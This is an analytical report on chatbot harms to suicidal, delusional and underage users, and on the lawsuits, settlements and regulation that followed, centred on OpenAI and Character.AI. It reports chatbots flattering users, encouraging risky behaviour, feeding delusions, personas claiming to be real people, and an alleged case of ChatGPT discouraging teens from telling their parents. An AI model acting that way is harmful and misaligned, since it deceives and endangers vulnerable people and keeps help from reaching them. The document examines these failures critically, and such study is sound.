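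The lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that lists the tool's accuracy on self-harm as up to 99.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool detects something rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a tool that never flagged anything would still classify about 99.95% of messages correctly.

ChatGPT responded to some of his messages by referring him to help, more than 100 times by OpenAI's count, but no person at the company appears to have responded. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an OpenAI post about its safeguards published four months after he died, describes human review only for users who plan to harm others. It says the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that system, even a perfect classifier would probably have led only to a blocked reply or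 another crisis number.

### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

In a post published on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its training.

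A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the statement is good evidence that the problem was real. It is weaker evidence of the problem's size, which later tests measured for particular models. The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI knew of the flaw and hid it. In the post, OpenAI says only that it had "learned over time", which leaves open whether it knew before Adam's death.

ChatGPT also had classifiers meant to block replies that violated the model's safety training. OpenAI wrote that these had let some content through, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. So in a long conversation, the model became more likely to write something dangerous, and the only remaining protection was a classifier that tended to err by underestimating the danger.

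The post also describes a gap unrelated to conversation length. OpenAI's early safeguards prioritized acute self-harm. Someone who hadn't slept for two nights might write that they were invincible and could drive around the clock, and ChatGPT might take this as play and encourage it. Such a user may be manic but hasn't mentioned suicide. Many of the people in delusional spirals wrote messages like this for weeks.

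The Decoder reports that in October 2025 OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer conversations, and that its share of satisfactory replies about suicide had risen from 77% to 91%. The same month, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests in which ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep appropriate boundaries in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios. The group may have tested a version from before the update. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to spot risk that emerges gradually.

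### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "furtherance of violent activities" and banned it, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the account didn't meet its threshold, which the website Seek Your Sounds reports was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

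OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account and banned it, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban can stop a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack, but it does not address the person's intention or alert anyone who could.

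Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. The province has since sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

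Whether a call to the police would have been enough depends on what she had written and what they could lawfully have done eight months before the attack. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misjudged the messages or applied a threshold that was too high.

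OpenAI's statements suggest that the problem was its threshold for referring users to the police. Sixteen days after the shooting, the company said it had since changed its policy and would now have referred the shooter's messages, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that by April its reviewers could refer a case even if the user had not stated a target, a means and a time. With a lower threshold, OpenAI will also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

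### Why a good detector flags mostly the wrong people

An invented example shows how many. Take 100,000 users, of whom 150 are at risk of suicide, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the people at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

people at risk and flagged = 0.95 × 150 = 142.5

people flagged by mistake = 0.01 × 99,850 = 998.5

The detector flags about 1,141 people, and about one in eight of them is at risk.

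The company can require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. The second row of this table is for a stricter setting, assumed to cut false alarms to 0.1% but catch only 60% of the people at risk.

| Setting | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 142 | 8 | 999 | 12% |
| Catches 60%, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 60 | 100 | 47% |

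The right setting depends on what a flag does. If it only adds a crisis number to the reply, the company should use the loose setting, because 999 mistaken flags would do little harm and missing 52 more people could do a lot. The same 999 mistakes would be intolerable if each flag sent a police car.

### Privacy, needless police visits and refusals

Human review weakens the objection to sending police. If reviewers read all 1,141 flagged conversations, dismissed 95% of the false alarms and passed on 90% of the real cases, about 178 people would remain, of whom 128 would be at risk and 50 would not. If the police visited all of them, more than one visit in four would be unnecessary.

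Some of the justified visits would also end badly, as the one to Alexander Taylor did, and most of the 128 would presumably have survived the week without a visit. Together, these are a strong argument for sending a relative or a crisis worker before the police, at least when the user threatens nobody else. The argument is weaker when the user describes an attack on other people, because those people have had no say in the risk.

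Human review causes a loss of privacy. The reviewers in the example have to read the conversations of 999 people who were not at risk, some of whom will have written about an affair, an illness or a crime. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. Those rules reduce the chance of a leak, but a stranger still reads the conversation. Some people who confide only in a chatbot might stop writing if they expected someone to read their messages.

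Human review on this scale would also be expensive. With a billion weekly users, the loose setting would flag 11.4 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would require about 24,000 full-time reviewers. A company that wants human review will therefore probably choose a stricter setting and miss more people.

The third objection is that if ChatGPT stopped talking to everyone the detector flagged, it would turn away 999 people who were not at risk along with 142 who were, and the 142 might be worse off for it. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines suggested the refusal "I can't answer that", which is reasonable when someone asks for instructions but cold when someone says he wants to die. The Raines' lawyers note that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books, and argue that it could have stopped the conversations about suicide too. But when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a book, the user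 can still talk to it about something else. It could similarly have refused to give Adam any information about methods and kept talking to him about his family.

### Estimating who is a minor

Most of the safeguards that companies added in 2025 and 2026 apply to teenagers, so they depend on knowing which users are teenagers. Character.AI's safeguard is the simplest. The company first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then banned them from it in November 2025. The ban removes the need to detect distress in those conversations, but it doesn't protect a child the company mistakes for an adult. It could also upset teenagers who are attached to a persona, as Replika's sudden change upset adults.

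OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026. Its software uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the software classifies someone as probably under 18, or the result is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults who are wrongly restricted can restore full access with a selfie, which an outside company checks.

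ChatGPT's age-detection software misclassifies both minors and adults. It classed about 12% of minors as adults, The Decoder reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would leave about 12 million without the extra protection. The rate may have improved since, but Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that OpenAI had published no error rates. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who object to proving their age. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI had conceded in advance that its plans were "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile.

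### Alerts to parents

In autumn 2025 OpenAI also introduced parental controls, which a parent and a teenager can use if both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI says that if the software detects that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and, if it finds signs of acute distress, contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. If the controls had existed a year earlier and Adam Raine had agreed to link his account, his flagged messages could have led OpenAI to alert his parents.

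OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that the chatbot must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user, and that parents with linked accounts can now receive alerts about eating disorders as well. OpenAI told Engadget that its full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted, and that it aims to send the alert within an hour.

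In independent tests reported in October 2025, Common Sense Media found that the alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late. Torney says in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that when the group tested again that November, the alerts took between 24 and more than 48 hours and sometimes never came, even though the messages explicitly mentioned suicide.

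The group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, then tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after the launch of the teenage version. It published the results in October 2026 as *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the parent received no alert for any of them. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

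Thirteen accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to show that something was wrong. If each account had an even chance of triggering an alert, the chance that none would is 1 in 8,192. This assumes that the accounts failed independently. All of them were new, and if OpenAI's software relies on a user's history, it may treat a new account differently from one that a teenager has used for a year. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to the technology blog Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI could support its claim by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

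The testers also objected that ChatGPT kept encouraging teenagers to talk during a crisis. Bot Mutiny reports that the new version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong a conversation, but still invited users to stay. This finding is harder to interpret than the missing alerts, because an invitation to keep talking may hold a teenager's attention until help arrives or may take the place of help, depending on whether the chatbot is also urging them to wake a parent.

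Even a reliable alert reaches only families who have linked their accounts. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the child safety researchers Torney and Radesky ask how many families have done so, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. Mathias Habib, the Lebanese 15-year-old, died three months after OpenAI began estimating users' ages. His family says ChatGPT knew he was a minor and alerted nobody. OpenAI's system would have alerted his parents only if they had linked an account to his.

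None of this covers adults, who were most of the people in the documented cases. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a notification. Zane Shamblin might have named a friend, but Stein-Erik Soelberg, who believed the people closest to him were plotting against him, might not have named anyone.

It is also unknown whether alerts to parents help teenagers. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the research behind the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, supports the alerts because involving the family is among the most effective treatments for adolescents with eating disorders. But she told Engadget that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wants OpenAI to test the alerts on a smaller group first to see whether the teenagers end up better off. Adam Raine wanted his mother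 to notice, and an alert might have told her what he couldn't. But a teenager who is afraid of a parent might stop confiding in anyone after the first alert.

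## What courts and regulators have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a user's death or psychosis. Judges have decided narrower questions, such as whether a family may sue, which court should hear the case and who may see the chat logs. Outside the courts, Italy has fined the maker of Replika, and California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to suicidal users.

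### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most families make several claims at once, because each one requires different proof.

To win a claim of defective design, the family must show that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous as built and that the defect contributed to the harm. Under strict liability, they don't have to show that the company was careless. The lawyers in the California cases listed ChatGPT's alleged defects in a petition that the Superior Court of California later granted. The list includes a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going and availability at all hours.

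John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that strict liability compensates visible harm but may discourage systems that do more good than harm. His worry is reasonable because courts rarely hear from people a chatbot has helped. But he is arguing about what the law should be, and his argument depends on a net benefit that nobody has measured.

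To prove failure to warn, the family must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users, and that a warning would have changed what happened. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, for example by releasing a model with too little testing. A deceptive marketing claim concerns what the company told the public, and state attorneys general can often bring one without proving that the product injured any particular person.

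Free speech is the broadest of the companies' three main defences. American courts have generally refused to hold the makers of books, films and games liable for what their audiences later did, and the companies want the same protection for what a chatbot writes.

A second defence is the user's own conduct. OpenAI used it when it argued that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. In California a jury can divide responsibility, so if it awards $10 million and finds the user 30% at fault, the family receives $7 million. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with exceptions. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee suicidal people using ChatGPT, because it estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That argument is stronger when a user attacks a stranger. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting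 at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The third defence is that the family can't prove the chatbot caused the harm. A civil jury needs to find only that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm, which is a lower standard than most scientists would accept. An earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim if the chatbot made things worse. But the family still has to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, often with poor evidence. Sewell Setzer's mother, for example, says in her complaint that his therapist didn't know he used Character.AI and attributed his troubles to social media.

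Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue there that its product didn't cause the harm or that the company wasn't at fault.

### The Setzer ruling and settlement

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is among the most detailed rulings on a death linked to a chatbot. Character.AI, its two founders and Google had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit by Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia. At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks whether it would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not decide what the chatbot did to the boy.

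| Claim | Conway's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | May proceed | The complaint describes faults in the app, such as the lack of age checks |
| Failure to warn | May proceed | Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger |
| Negligence | May proceed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Deceptive trade practices | May proceed | Personas insisted they were real people, and the boy allegedly believed it |
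| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and was not directed at Garcia |

Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its personas to video game characters, which the Supreme Court protects, but she found that it had not adequately explained how the two were alike. She also cited a Supreme Court justice's suggestion that when a company leaves a decision to an AI model, the result may not express any person's choice. The company could have raised the argument again once there was evidence.

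The judge also compromised on design, treating the app as a product where the complaint concerned its features but not where it concerned "ideas or expressions" within it. The family could therefore argue that the lack of age checks, the human mannerisms and the absence of any way to block indecent content were product defects, but not that the words "come home to me" were one.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls that line "illusory" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument is strongest for sycophancy, which exists only in what the chatbot writes, and weaker for alerts to parents, which a company could add without changing the chatbot's replies. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online. A month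 later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, though chatbots may raise different questions.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let the claims against Google continue because Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model began at Google and depended on its computing services. Goldman objects that any company that supplies a model to another could then be liable for the finished product, which matters for companion apps because many run on other companies' models. He also notes that Google might have answered evidence of its early safety concerns by showing what it or Character.AI had fixed since.

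The defendants had no automatic right to appeal at that point, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by FIRE, a free-speech organisation that considers Conway's analysis cursory. On 7 January 2026, before any trial, they agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covers the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. Those suits came from Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen it.

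The companies did not disclose the settlement terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement doesn't show that the chatbot caused the death. Conway's order is a ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### The cases against OpenAI

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 suits against OpenAI for joint management. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raine family and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination prevents contradictory rulings and repeated demands for the same documents, but it can delay the case of a family that sued early. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to the group. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the common question as whether GPT-4o was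 a defective product.

By late November the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues. If the company wins that argument, the families lose the advantage of strict liability but could still try to prove that OpenAI was careless. The Florida court's distinction between an app's features and its ideas may influence the California court but doesn't bind it.

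Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, separately from the state suit over his mother's death. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not continue alongside the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He was ruling on the overlap between the lawsuits and did not decide whether ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions.

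In the same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account blocked and to give his chat logs to his former girlfriend's legal team within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence after leaving a mental health facility. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company had refused to act for months. The order shows that a court can intervene in moderation quickly when someone appears to be in danger, before deciding who is liable.

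### Nine state governments

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. On training, they allege that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show the company trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing.

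According to some of the complaints, users can easily get around the moderation safeguards. The states also allege that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent and does too little to identify which users are children. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

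OpenAI replied that it has safety protections for children and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

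This average could include a few very heavy users. If 100 teenagers average 14 minutes a day, one of them could be spending 3.7 hours a day, as Adam Raine's parents say he did, while the other 99 average about 12 minutes.

The states may also secure changes by settling before trial. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen safety measures in a settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI could require age checks or alerts to parents without determining whether ChatGPT had caused any death.

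### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced on 12 October 2026 that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the US process that lets a company reorganise or sell its business under court supervision. It cited high costs and potential liability from lawsuits among its reasons. Besides the families' suits, it faced legal action from Kentucky, which alleged that its chatbots endangered children, and Pennsylvania, which objected to personas posing as licensed doctors.

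A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share whatever is left with other creditors. They can normally keep suing other defendants, which makes Google's role in the earlier suits more important. A state can usually keep trying to stop unlawful conduct, but it can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. The families who settled in January can probably keep the money if the company had already paid them. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any money was still due.

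In early December a buyer won the Character.ai platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). Buyers in such sales often acquire the assets free of existing claims. If this buyer does, people harmed before the sale would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds, the company's insurance or another defendant.

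The sale also includes users' data. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). Users told these personas about sexual fantasies, abuse and suicidal thoughts, and they did not choose the new owner. Character.AI says it will keep the service running and will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. But a 13-year-old who registered as an adult may still have her conversations sold.

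Deleting the children's conversations would protect their privacy but could destroy evidence. A family that has not yet sued may need those logs to show what a persona wrote, so the court would have to order someone to keep them.

### Regulators and companion chatbot laws

In spring 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, following a 2023 order against the app. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not properly explained that use and had not checked users' ages. The authority considered Luka's later age checks still inadequate and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model. Because the fine rested on data protection law, the authority didn't have to prove that Replika had made anyone ill, and the decision provides no evidence that it did.

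In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release, approve personas, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law or require changes to any chatbot. It began a comparable study of social media in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

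California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may include general assistants as well as companion apps. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services.

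An operator must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging these users to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they issued crisis referrals.

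The disclosure rule would fit Thongbue Wongbandue's case well, because he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. ChatGPT often referred Adam Raine to help and still gave the troubling replies, so the referral rule fits his case badly, and an annual total of referrals wouldn't reveal the problem. The law also requires companies to prevent harmful content, which is more demanding, but it leaves them to design the protocol, and a court may have to decide what counts as a good one.

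New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders to both adults and children that the companion is not human. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. State enforcement may work better than California's private suits for users who are embarrassed by their conversations or don't realise that anyone broke a rule.

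### What lawsuits could bring to light

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The lawyers in the San Francisco cases expect to examine terabytes of data and to question corporate employees and experts. Researchers have been unable to get much of this information.

The companies' copies of the conversations may include the system prompt, notes saved from earlier chats, classifier scores recorded at the time and any decision by a human reviewer. They could show what the unpublished part of Soelberg's chats contains and whether OpenAI's system flagged Raine's messages while he was alive.

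Training records could show what each change to GPT-4o did. OpenAI may have tested versions with and without the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or measured how different versions answered people in distress. Lawyers could also question witnesses under oath about the warnings before the April 2025 update, since OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about them.

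The most useful scientific evidence would be conversations from people who were not harmed, and a court can order a company to produce them. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. If severe reality distortion were as common in ChatGPT as researchers found it to be in Claude, about one conversation in 1,300, a sample of that size would contain roughly 15,000 examples. Experts could compare these with ordinary conversations of the same length and check whether the plaintiffs' logs in lawsuits over chatbot harm are unusual.

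Researchers might still never see the evidence from these lawsuits. Judges often restrict it to the lawyers and their experts, and OpenAI has already filed Raine's chat transcripts under seal. Settlements can also end a case before the evidence becomes public, as happened in the Setzer case. A state that sues could make disclosure to independent researchers a condition of settling. A family may be unable to demand this if it needs money or wants the case to end.
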